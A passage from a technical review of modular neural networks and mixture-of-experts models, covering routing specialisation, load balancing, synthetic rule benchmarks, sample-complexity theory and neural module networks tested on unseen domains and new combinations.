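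The argument for experts is that recognising objects involves if/else rules, such as "if this patch is part of a tooth, check whether it curves", and a router followed by experts has the same structure. Li and colleagues proved that with N experts, one of which runs per patch, the alignment value is N + 1 times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest part, which may be the router or an expert. Suppose there are six rules, an expert needs 100 examples for each rule it has to learn, and the router needs no more than 100. One expert learning all the rules gives 2 × 600 = 1,200, six experts give 7 × 100 = 700, and twelve give 13 × 100 = 1,300. Extra experts therefore help by lowering the alignment value until there is about one per rule, after which they raise it. Nobody knows how many rules real images involve, so the theorem can't be used to choose the number of experts.

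To see what the experts learned, Li and colleagues trained GMoE on bird photographs and three artificially restyled versions of them. One expert processed beaks and tails, another processed legs, and two mostly processed the background. In the examples they show, the same experts usually processed the same parts in all four styles. This supports the idea that experts specialise in visual attributes, but the link between experts and body parts was measured on training images, so it isn't evidence about how the router treats an unfamiliar style.

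### What the experts added on DomainBed

The table shows accuracy on unseen domains under DomainBed's leave-one-out procedure. All four systems used ERM. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the first but had longer and more elaborate pretraining on ImageNet.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, better pretrained | Plain vision transformer | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
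| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 49.9 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Mean | 63.8 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.9 |

GMoE beats the usual ResNet-50 baseline by 4.1 points on average, but much of that gain does not come from its experts. The clearest case is DomainNet, where GMoE scores 48.7 after 15,000 training steps and the baseline scores 41.2 after 5,000. Better pretraining and 15,000 training steps raise ResNet-50 to 45.3, which accounts for 4.1 of the 7.5-point gap. Switching to a transformer trained for the same number of steps adds 2.0 points, and the experts add the last 1.4. When the original ResNet-50, the transformer and GMoE all trained for 5,000 steps, they scored 41.2, 42.4 and 44.6, so the transformer added 1.2 points and the experts 2.2.

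The pattern was different on Terra Incognita, where the plain transformer scored 5.2 points below ResNet-50 and adding experts raised its score by 6.5. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers rely more on shape and convolutional networks like ResNet-50 more on texture. Terra Incognita contains only wildlife photographs, so fur texture probably stays useful from one camera to the next, and the experts may have recovered some of what the transformer lost. The better-pretrained ResNet-50 still beat GMoE by 1.4 points.

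The mean row is a fairer summary of what the experts contribute. GMoE is about 2 points ahead of both the better-pretrained ResNet-50 and the plain transformer, which are nearly equal. That lead is as large as many of the improvements reported on DomainBed. But GMoE also has 56% more parameters than the plain transformer, and the comparison doesn't include a monolithic transformer of the same total size.

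Averaging weights gave most of the same gain without any modules. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, raised the plain transformer's mean from 65.5 to 67.4, half a point below GMoE. Applying SWAD to GMoE gave 68.5, so the experts still added 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 without SWAD.

The placement of the experts affected GMoE's accuracy more than their presence did. When Li and colleagues put experts in every second block instead of only two late ones, GMoE did worse than the plain transformer on all five datasets, by 10 points on Office-Home. They suggest that the rules for combining visual attributes belong in the later layers. Another possibility is that there were too many experts for the data, since each one trains on only a fraction of the patches and most of these datasets are small. The cosine router made less difference, adding 0.2 to 1.8 points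 over an ordinary one.

Li and colleagues also report a 42.3% improvement over ResNet-50 when both models were trained only on paintings. That figure averages the relative gains on five test domains, and it is so high mainly because accuracy on quick drawings rose from 2.2% to 5.3%. Mean accuracy on the five domains rose from 27.0% to 31.9%, but the plain transformer had already reached 31.4%. The experts therefore added about half a percentage point when there was only one training domain.

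### Invariance shared by only some domains

GMoE relies on its architecture to find patterns that hold across domains. Most earlier methods instead add a penalty that pushes a network to represent, say, elephants in the same way in every training domain. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues argue in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that this requirement is too strict. Skin texture might be a reliable clue in photographs and paintings, while outline might be reliable in sketches and clip art. A representation that has to match across all four would lose both clues.

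The requirement also gets harder to meet as domains are added. Three training domains make three pairs to align, and ten make 45. Nguyen and colleagues proved that if the representation matches exactly across all the domains, adding another cannot increase the information it carries about the correct label. The result concerns the training domains, and a representation with less of this information might still work better on a new domain, which is the reason for seeking invariance.

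MESSI puts six experts and a router after a pretrained vision transformer. All six experts run, with different weights. MESSI is given no information about which domains belong together. For each expert, it measures how much of a class the expert handles in each domain. If one expert handles most of the elephants in both photographs and paintings, the training penalty pushes its representations of those two groups together. If it handles few sketched elephants, the penalty is weaker for pairs that include sketches. Further terms encourage the router to weight the experts decisively for each image and to use all of them overall, and encourage the experts to produce different outputs.

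On four DomainBed datasets, leaving out VLCS, MESSI averaged 66.2% and a plain transformer of the same size averaged 61.9%. GMoE averaged 64.2% in Nguyen and colleagues' rerun and 64.9% in its original results, so MESSI's lead over it is between 1.3 and 2 points. On DomainNet, the largest of the four, MESSI scored 48.6%, and GMoE's original score was 48.7%.

Their experiments on PACS show where the gain came from. All these versions have the same experts and router.

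| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Experts with no alignment penalty | 89.1 |
| Penalty on all pairs of domains | 87.1 |
| Penalty on randomly chosen pairs | 87.0 |
| Penalty on pairs chosen by the router, without the terms for decisive and balanced routing | 89.0 |
| Full method | 90.9 |

Aligning everything lowered the score by 2 points, which supports the claim that global invariance is too strict. But aligning only the pairs the router chose was no better than aligning nothing until the two routing terms were added. Experts with no alignment scored almost 3 points above the plain transformer's 86.2, a larger gain than the rest of the method added.

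A second experiment used digits that varied in rotation and colour, and increased the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3% and ended at 73.5%. The best version of CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across all domains, peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%. CORAL lost more as its penalty got stronger, up to 7.9 points, as the theory would predict. MESSI took about six times as long to train as GMoE.

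### Whether learned experts specialise by domain

The experts in GMoE and MESSI appear to specialise in attributes or in groups of domains, and both systems were tested on domains missing from their training. Research on language models has instead mostly examined what the experts do on familiar text.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from EMO's developers, studied three mixture-of-experts language models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave the models questions from MMLU, a 57-subject exam, grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, law and biomedicine, and recorded the weights the router gave each expert. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and varied little in rank.

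They found two to five such experts in each of the layers they highlight, and called them a "standing committee". Out of 64 or 128 experts, these few received 29.7% to 70.5% of the routing weight. The lists of top experts for any two domains also had an average overlap of about 0.87 (the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one). For comparison, two lists of eight with seven experts in common would score 0.78.

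Wang, Xu and colleagues report that the committee captures most of the routing weight. This is true of the highlighted layers in DeepSeek and Qwen but not in OLMoE, where the share was 30–44%. The measurement may also have a problem, because by default they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few words whatever the subject, and if these did, some of the overlap would reflect the format. This would not affect their finding that words like "which", "the" and "in" repeatedly go to the same committee members in at least three of the nine domains, while technical terms are spread over many experts.

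They also tested whether the committee matters by switching it off in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. However, they didn't switch off an equally busy set of other experts for comparison, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the committee has a special role or because the layer lost most of its routing weight.

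Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached a different conclusion by studying experts one at a time. They collected text on which an expert had a large effect and had a language model describe what the expert seemed to do. A second model then used the description to predict which other passages would activate the expert. These predictions scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical names ending in "-ine" or "-ase". A few followed subjects, such as legal citations or the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts are narrow task specialists instead of experts on a broad field like biology.

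They also compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer, and found that experts looked more specialised with the vocabulary sorted into 5,000 groups than into 10. This is weaker evidence than the descriptions and examples, because a finer division almost always makes two distributions look more different.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a layer can have a few experts that process grammar across several subjects and many that each do one small job. Both kinds of expert often do work that has little to do with the subject of the text. This could help on unseen domains. A poem also has articles, conjunctions and commas, so a model new to poetry could process it with a new combination of familiar operations. But neither study tested this, since both analysed kinds of text that the models had almost certainly trained on. Earlier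 work had found that models with token-by-token routing lost performance outside their training domains.

### How load balancing affects specialisation

Whether experts specialise by domain also depends on how developers train them. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the ideal arrangement was fairly clear. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts, four of which processed each token, so ideally each language would have its own four experts. Their measure, routing purity, is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. An expert with 70% Thai, 20% Hindi and 10% Arabic tokens would score 0.7.

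Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations and found that the most important factor was the number of text sequences over which the load-balancing penalty applied. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less. If the penalty applies to one sequence at a time, a Thai article has to use all 32 experts about equally, so none can specialise in Thai. If it applies to 64 sequences together, the Thai articles can use four experts while the Korean ones use another four, and the total is still balanced. Applying the penalty over more sequences also helped a model with 9.6 billion parameters, most of all on specialised text such as mathematics papers.

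Many public training programs balance the load across experts using only the text on a single processor, which may be one sequence. The lack of domain experts in existing models could therefore partly be a side effect of their training. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect that load balancing works against a natural tendency to centralise, and results from the testbed suggest that balancing over so little text is a large part of the problem.

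Falke and colleagues also trained models with a fixed router that sent tokens to the four experts for their language. Applying this rule to every token gave the worst results, because digits, punctuation and names appear in all eight languages. Applying it only to the half of tokens most distinctive of a language, and learning the routing for the rest, beat every fully learned router. This suggests that domain experts are useful for some tokens and shared experts for others. However, the validation text again came from the same eight languages. Leaving out one language, such as Hindi, and measuring which experts its tokens used would have been a simple test of an unseen domain.

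### Training for usable subsets

EMO, the 2026 model with 128 experts per layer, is trained so that groups of experts do specialise by subject, without anyone labelling the text. Wang and colleagues relied on documents usually being about one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. Each token's eight experts must then come from that pool. If d is 32, a biology article might use one quarter of the experts and a film review another.

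Training with one fixed pool size made the model work badly at other sizes, so Wang and colleagues picked the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to all 127 experts that the router controls (one more expert is always active). They also had to balance the load over many documents at once, because balancing over a few made training unstable. This fits the testbed's results.

EMO's experts ended up grouped by topics such as health, film reviews and US politics. Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts most relevant to each MMLU subject and deleted the rest. The table shows the approximate loss of accuracy in points.

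| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 15 | 3 |

With all its experts available, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five groups of tests than a standard model trained on the same trillion tokens, and 0.4 points higher on MMLU. So the modular structure did little harm to general performance, but didn't improve it.

These results show that EMO has modules in the sense of separable parts, which standard mixture-of-experts models mostly lack. They don't show that it performs better on unseen domains, because Wang and colleagues didn't keep any subject out of pretraining. Choosing a subset also required examples from the target subject, although one to five were enough. Under Mucsányi and colleagues' definition, that makes it domain adaptation, like DEMix with its 100 sample passages. EMO could still give an unfamiliar document its own pool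 without a label, which is an advantage over systems with fixed domains. A useful test would be to remove one subject from pretraining, such as all legal text, and compare EMO with a standard model on contracts.

### Modules inside monolithic models

If specialisation can emerge in a mixture-of-experts layer, it could also emerge in a monolithic model, which would blur the contrast between them. Herbst and colleagues compared the two designs by testing how many neurons (individual numbers inside a feedforward block) it takes to detect a concept, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX. They trained simple classifiers on between 1 and 64 neurons for 58 concepts in 12 models.

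In mixture-of-experts models, a classifier often did nearly as well with a single neuron as with many. In monolithic models, classifiers usually did much worse with one neuron but caught up as they used more, so these models contain much of the same information, spread over overlapping groups of neurons. OLMoE beat a monolithic model from the same family with 7 billion parameters, although it uses only about 1 billion per token.

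The method favours the experts somewhat. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 candidates, whereas a monolithic model has only one feedforward block per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens sent to it, which the router had already partly sorted.

A group of neurons that detects a concept isn't necessarily a module, because the rest of the network may need the same neurons for other things. Wang and colleagues' deletion test would be a better check. If one could remove most of a monolithic model's neurons and lose accuracy only on some subjects, the remaining neurons would be a usable module for the others. Training can encourage this structure. The 2025 study of Poisson-noise regularisation reported that modular connections emerged in ordinary networks, although the network that generalised in the study's toy test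 had separate channels built in.

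## Modules matched to the structure of a task

Nobody knows the true parts of natural text or photographs, so it is hard to say whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer have found them. Some researchers therefore invent tasks whose parts they know, then compare networks that divide the work to match those parts with networks that don't. These tests favour modular networks, because a matching division exists by design. They can still measure how large the advantage gets under good conditions, and how much of it remains when a network has to find the division by itself.

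The bell-shaped surface from *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* is a simple example of where the advantage comes from. Its height is a function of the first input multiplied by a function of the second. Suppose the training data cover three of the four corners, and the height is 0.9 when both inputs are low and 0.3 when only one of them is high. Because the surface is a product, its height where both are high must be 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.1. A fully connected network can fit the same three corners and give any height in the fourth. In the experiment, the modular network's two channels each learned a quadratic curve, which is the logarithm of a bell curve up to a scale and a constant, so the network had found the surface's two factors. A network generalises to the missing region if its architecture can represent very few functions that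 fit the training data.

### A benchmark made of rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran a much larger test on data generated from rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names a rule. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 has the values 2 and 1 and rule 2 has −1 and 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 4 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. Two harder versions use sequences in which the rule can change from one item to the next. For attention networks, the rule determines which other items to look up and how to combine them. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, it determines how to update a running state.

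Every input includes the rule label, so an ideal modular system would have one module per rule and use the label to choose the module. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs that come progressively closer to this ideal.

| Design | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One network processes the numbers and the label |
| Modular | Each module processes the numbers and the label and produces an answer and a confidence score, and the system averages the answers by confidence |
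| Modular-op | The same, except that a router computes the weights from the label alone |
| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The label selects the module directly, so each module learns exactly one rule |

All four had roughly the same number of parameters, and the modular ones had as many modules as rules. Mittal and colleagues varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and tried five network sizes and two kinds of answer (the number itself or only its sign). They trained 25 networks for each combination, about 20,000 in total.

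They also proved that, given enough capacity, each design in the table can represent everything that the designs below it can. A large enough monolithic network could therefore compute exactly what the ideal modular one does, so any difference in the results comes from which solution training finds.

GT-Modular won most of the comparisons, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and learned faster. Its advantage was small with few rules but substantial with many. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or sometimes better. Modular-op did better than the ordinary modular system, particularly with many rules, but not as well as GT-Modular. Part of the ordinary system's problem is therefore that its choice of module depends on x₁ and x₂, which are irrelevant to that choice.

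The shift to unfamiliar inputs was fairly mild. Mittal and colleagues doubled the variance of the random numbers, or tested on sequences of up to 30 items after training on sequences of 10, but kept the rules the same. They acknowledge that scores on these inputs often closely tracked scores on familiar ones, much as in Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiment. For future work, they suggest a harder test that requires combinations of rules that never occur together in training.

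Mittal and colleagues also did not tune settings such as the learning rate for each design, so the monolithic or modular networks might have done better with tuning. They generated fresh examples at every training step, so no network ran short of data. If modules help mainly by making better use of scarce data, this benchmark would understate their value.

### Why modules often fail to specialise

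The gap between the ordinary modular system and GT-Modular is a failure of training, and Mittal and colleagues measured two sides of it. One is collapse, where the system neglects some of its modules. For R equally common rules and R modules, their worst-case measure is

1 − R × (the share of the work done by the least-used module).

If four modules are each used 25% of the time, the collapse score is 0. If the shares are 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%, the score is 1, and the most used module is probably handling two rules. Specialisation measures how closely the choice of module depends on the rule. A system that picked modules at random would use them all equally, so it would have no collapse, but it would have no specialisation either.

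Trained systems specialised better than random choice but fell far short of GT-Modular. Both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules increased. Even Modular-op had these problems, although its router only had to learn to match each label with a different module. A likely reason is the feedback already described for mixture-of-experts layers, which can leave one module with two rules and another with none.

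*Modular Networks* (2018) reports that earlier routers trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good choices after they are made, tended to collapse to using only one or two modules unless developers added a penalty. The paper's own method repeatedly looks for a good choice of modules for each training example, then trains the modules on the examples assigned to them and the router to reproduce those assignments. This kept the modules in use without a penalty. In language modelling, the modular networks also generalised better. In image classification, they reached higher training accuracy than the baseline but did no better on new images, so avoiding collapse is not enough by itself to improve generalisation.

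*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023) studies the same difficulty mathematically, using modules simple enough to analyse exactly. In its analysis, a system needs a modular architecture to handle new combinations reliably, but its modules must also specialise, which happens only under particular conditions. This matters for unseen data because the system cannot reuse a module as a separate part if that module has learned two rules at once, and a collapsed system is in effect a smaller monolithic network with some idle weights.

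### How much data each design needs

The theoretical case for modules is strongest when data are scarce. Boopathy (2022), in *Towards More Generalizable Neural Networks via Modularity*, measured the difficulty of generalising on a task by how much information a network's built-in assumptions must supply. This difficulty depends heavily on the number of dimensions along which the network has to generalise. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, proved that on a task with modular structure, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the task's dimension, while the number a modular network needs doesn't depend on it. The dimension is the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels or words.

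Suppose a network has to distinguish ten levels of each input. The possible inputs then form a grid, with 100 cells for two inputs and a million for six. A network that assumes nothing about the task needs examples from a large share of those cells. Now suppose the answer is a sum of two functions, each of which depends on only one of the six inputs. A network with one module for each function has 2 × 10 = 20 values to learn, and every example helps train both modules. If the task grew to 20 inputs but still had two such parts, the modular network would still have 20 values to learn, while the grid would have 10²⁰ cells.

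The saving occurs only if the task really breaks down into parts that each use few dimensions and the network is divided in the same way. The modules in the example could not represent a term that depended on all six inputs together, however much data they had. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) states the same condition when it cites the advantage of modular networks, and notes that a constant number of examples can then be enough on controlled benchmarks. GMoE's alignment theorem relies on a similar match between architecture and task.

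The grid also leaves out the problem of learning which inputs matter to each module, and the theorem's benefit appears only if training solves it. In one of Boopathy and colleagues' test tasks, the answer is a sum of sine waves, each varying along one direction in the input space. If a module starts with a random direction, training has to turn it towards the right one. In a space with 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the correct one, so the module initially gets a very weak signal about which way to turn.

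Boopathy and colleagues developed a learning rule that helps modular networks exploit a task's structure. It improved generalisation on high-dimensional modular tasks, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One of these tasks, Compositional CIFAR-10, combines several small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, into each input, and the network has to identify the class of every photograph. With three photographs there are 1,000 ordered combinations of classes, and with six there are a million, so no training set covers them all. The benefit of a special learning rule fits Mittal and colleagues' results, where imposing the correct specialisation helped much more than providing modules alone.

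Each class appears in the training data, so the test measures generalisation to new combinations of classes rather than to unfamiliar kinds of image. A developer who knew that each input consisted of separate photographs could cut them apart and run one ordinary classifier on each, and the combinations would no longer matter. The usefulness of a special learning rule therefore depends on how much the developer already knows about the task's structure.

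### How much of the structure a developer must know

Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, examined how much a developer needs to know about a task's modular structure. Using tasks with a simple, known structure, they compared architectures ranging from dense monolithic networks, which assume nothing about the task, to hierarchical modular networks that reuse the same module wherever the task repeats an operation. Reusing modules significantly improved generalisation and learning efficiency, and was particularly valuable when data were scarce.

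Reusing a module gives it more practice from each training example. In a task of the form h(g(a, b), g(c, d)), the same unknown function g applies to two pairs of inputs. A developer who knows only that a and b belong together, and that c and d belong together, can build a separate module for each pair, and each module gets one practice case from every training example. A developer who also knows that the same function applies to both pairs can build one shared module, which gets two cases from every example. If the task used g eight times, the shared module would get eight.

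Reusing a module also makes more inputs familiar. Suppose the pair (3, 7) appears in training as c and d but never as a and b. If the two pairs have separate modules, the one for a and b has never been trained on (3, 7), whereas a shared module has. For some real tasks, we know which operations repeat, since a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in a picture. It is much less clear which operations repeat in summarising a contract, and the experiments by Patil and colleagues measure how much such knowledge helps, not how to acquire it.

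A developer may not need to know what the modules are if the training tasks combine them in enough ways. *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally* (2023) tests this with a "teacher" network that mixes a few modules from a fixed, hidden set for each task. A "student" network learns from the teacher's outputs without any information about the modules. The student is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, and it builds those weights by adding up modules of its own. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly must have recovered the teacher's modules, up to a linear transformation.

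If the teacher has 20 modules and each task uses three, there are 1,140 possible combinations, but the number the student needs to see in training grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Roughly speaking, each module is an unknown and each combination supplies an equation, so the student needs about as many combinations as there are modules. In experiments with limited data, modular students generalised to new combinations and monolithic ones did not. However, the modular student was built to combine modules in the same way as the teacher, so it already had the structure of the solution, though it still had to learn the content.

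Knowing a task's structure can also shorten training. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learned to square two numbers at once from 1,000 examples in which the second number was zero 99% of the time. From almost all of 100 random starting points, the network took at least twice as long to learn to square the second number as the first. Each answer depends on only one of the numbers, so a developer who knows this can split the network into two unconnected halves, which speeds up training. Faster training doesn't by itself imply better results on unseen data.

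### When the monolithic approach does as well or better

In *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019) found that training modules separately can speed up learning but hurt generalisation. They trained networks to sort lists of digits. The system keeps two pointers, A and B, to positions in the list. At each step, a control module chooses one of five operations: move A to the right, move B to the right, return B to the position just after A, swap the two digits, or stop. Each operation except stopping has its own neural module.

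Castillo-Bolado and colleagues trained this system in two ways. They either trained each module separately on examples of its own operation and then assembled the modules, or trained the same modules together on complete sorting runs, which they call monolithic training. Separate training was faster by orders of magnitude, even when the modules' training times were added together. But the jointly trained system did better on lists longer than any in training, and its accuracy declined more slowly and smoothly as the lists grew.

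Both systems have the same modules, so the experiment is better evidence about how to train modules than about whether to have them. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues also tried an ordinary recurrent network without modules, and it never learned to sort. They suspect that the separately trained modules generalised worse because their training also required them to cope with random noise in their inputs and produce answers very close to 0 or 1. These modules also learned from single steps, whereas joint training sends back information from every step of a run. A learning rate five times higher cut the modules' training time by more than half and slightly improved their results on longer lists, so some of the gap may have come from poor tuning.

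Modules did better when the baseline was a non-modular network. In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on a memory task, adding modules gradually as the task got harder. The modular networks learned faster, generalised better and coped better with some kinds of disturbance than equivalent non-modular ones. They still performed well when the connections inside the modules were fixed and only those between modules were trained. This result is about architecture, whereas the sorting experiment compared two training procedures for the same architecture.

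The theoretical case against modules comes mostly from Agarwala and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that a single network can learn many unrelated tasks. In supporting experiments, a single network's error barely rose as they added more clusters of data, each with its own classification rule. Single networks also learned to answer database queries, such as the highest price among the countries meeting up to five conditions, and explained 92–95% of the variation in the answers. In the decision-tree tests, however, the network had 32 hidden units for each branch's function, so its size grew with the number of tasks, much as a modular system's would.

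This looks hard to square with the claim that monolithic networks need exponentially more data, but the two results probably concern different kinds of function. Agarwala and colleagues bounded the data needed to learn a smooth function g of a weighted sum of the inputs, when each input is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to

(β g̃′(β) + g̃(0))² / ε²,

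where β is the length of the list of weights, ε is the permitted error, g̃ is the power series of g with every coefficient made positive, and g̃′ is its slope. The number of inputs doesn't appear. For a sine wave, g̃′(β) is the hyperbolic cosine of β, so the bound grows very fast with β, which controls how many times the wave rises and falls. Going from β = 5 to β = 10 multiplies the bound by about 88,000.

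A monolithic network can therefore learn a gently varying function from a modest amount of data, however many inputs there are. The bound guarantees little for a function with many rapid changes, which a grid with many cells represents fairly well. It is only an upper limit, so it can't show that a monolithic network would fail on such a function. Still, it suggests that matching modules help most on tasks that combine many inputs with a lot of fine detail. Agarwala and colleagues also see other advantages in modules, since running only part of a network takes less computation and it may be clearer what each part does.

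More recent experiments have weakened the idea that only modular designs can handle new combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard networks learn to generalise across tasks built from shared parts if the networks and their training data are large enough. The main condition is that the training tasks must cover enough of the possible ones. This result partly revises that of the 2023 teacher–student paper, which Schug also worked on and in which monolithic networks failed.

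More data doesn't replace that coverage. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of image data separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in it. Models learned to handle new combinations when the variety increased, but not when only the number of images did. If the training set shows only red cubes and blue spheres, another million pictures of them won't help with a blue cube, whereas a few other pairings of colour and shape might. With enough variety, standard networks began to represent an image as a sum of separate contributions from each attribute, which does much of what a modular design would do.

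These results support built-in modules only for combinations that the training data cover poorly. The web text used to train large language models combines subjects and styles in so many ways that it may leave few common pairings for modules to help with. Modules are more likely to help with parsing Guaraní, because hardly any training data combine that language with that task.

Whether modular structure helps also depends on how closely the new task is related to the old ones. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied networks that have to respond to the same input differently in different contexts, for example by sorting objects by colour in one and by shape in another. Ordinary networks often developed separate groups of units for separate contexts on their own. These networks quickly learned a new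 context related to the ones they had already learned, but when the new context was unrelated, networks with less organised representations learned it faster.

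## Recombining modules for questions, instructions and navigation

Researchers have also tested modules on tasks closer to everyday use, such as answering questions about pictures, carrying out household instructions and finding objects in a home. People can name the steps of these tasks, so a developer can build a module for each step. No training set covers every combination of steps, objects and rooms, but a system that recombines its modules well should handle combinations it was not trained on.

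### Grey cubes and red cylinders

The usual test leaves some combinations out of training but includes their parts. For example, the training pictures might show only grey cubes and red cylinders, while the test pictures show red cubes. Every colour and shape is familiar, so a network that treats the two separately should recognise a red cube. But in the training pictures every red object is a cylinder and every grey one is a cube, so a network can answer every question about shape correctly by looking at colour.

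A neural module network is designed to avoid this by assembling small networks to match the steps of a question. For "Is the green object left of the 2?", a program generator produces a plan: find the green object, find the 2, and check whether one is left of the other. An execution engine connects the matching modules from a library so that the two "find" modules pass their outputs to the "left of" module. An image encoder first turns the picture into visual features, and a classifier turns the last module's output into an answer. A developer can therefore divide the system at three stages: the encoder, the modules in the middle and the classifier.

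D’Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared ways of dividing it. They gave every network the correct plan for each question, so their results concern the modules and not the harder job of working out the plan. At one extreme, a single module in the middle stage does every step. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

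output = r(W₁(g ⊙ r(W₂[x; y]))),

where x and y are its inputs, W₁ and W₂ are its weights, r replaces negative numbers with zero, and g is a list of multipliers that depends on the step. "Green" and "left of" use the same weights and differ only in g. At the other extreme, every step has its own weights. D'Amario and colleagues added a middle option with one set of weights for all colours, another for all spatial relations and so on, in which g selects the particular colour or relation.

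Their simplest pictures showed handwritten digits that varied in digit, colour, size and lighting, with 450 possible combinations. The networks trained on 210,000 examples of some combinations and then answered questions about others. All the designs were close to 100% accurate on familiar combinations, but accuracy on new ones could be very low when training covered few combinations. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help, which fits the later finding by Uselis and colleagues that variety matters more than quantity.

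Giving each group of steps its own image encoder worked best on all four kinds of question. Sharing everything worked worst, and giving every step its own weights came in between. Some of the gaps were about 15 points. Dividing the encoder helped more than dividing the later stages, although earlier module networks rarely divided it. One plausible explanation is that a shared encoder has to pass on colour, shape and size together, and later modules can't undo any confusion between them, but D'Amario and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

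They then divided the encoder of Vector-NMN, one of the strongest module networks of the time, into eight groups. They tested it on computer-generated scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing.

| Questions | One shared encoder | One encoder per group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations, all questions | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| New combinations, all questions | 73.2% | 77.3% |
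| New combinations, "what colour is it?" | 60% | 67% |
| New combinations, "what shape is it?" | 40% | 52% |
| New combinations, "are they the same shape?" | 89% | 79% |

Dividing the encoder raised accuracy by 4.1 points on new combinations and lowered it by 3.6 on familiar ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if at least nearly half of all questions resemble the new ones. The scenes contain three shapes, so the shared encoder's 40% on questions about shape is only a little better than guessing. Even the divided encoder got almost half of them wrong. Separate encoders evidently reduce the confusion between colour and shape but don't remove it, perhaps because the shape encoder can still use colour as a clue.

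The table compares only modular networks, so it shows how much to divide a system but not whether to divide it. D'Amario and colleagues report that module networks also beat two non-modular designs on new combinations, though a network given the correct plan has an advantage over one that has to interpret the question.

### Images with several things wrong

A chain of modules can also handle images corrupted in more than one way. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn or a swirl. They tested the networks on 160 unseen sequences of two to six corruptions.

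The modular system starts with an ordinary network trained on clean images. With that network frozen, a separate module for each corruption learns to turn the network's internal representation of a damaged image into something like its representation of the clean one. If an image is both blurred and inverted, the system applies both modules.

The experiments used three collections of images: handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces. The modular system had a higher mean accuracy than the monolithic networks at every number of corruptions, except on faces with two corruptions, where a monolithic network trained to represent all versions of an image alike did slightly better. Otherwise, that training improved only a little on empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The monolithic networks did fairly well with two or three corruptions but were rarely better than guessing with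 five or six.

The modular system had a large information advantage over ERM, because someone has to tell it which corruptions each test image contains. The results also varied a lot between training runs, mainly because the best layer for each module was hard to identify from familiar images. Mason and colleagues ran every experiment three times and presented the run they considered most instructive. In another run, the modular system did substantially worse on faces. The experiment is fairly good evidence that modules for single corruptions can work in sequence, but not that a system could choose the right sequence for itself.

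### Household instructions in unseen rooms

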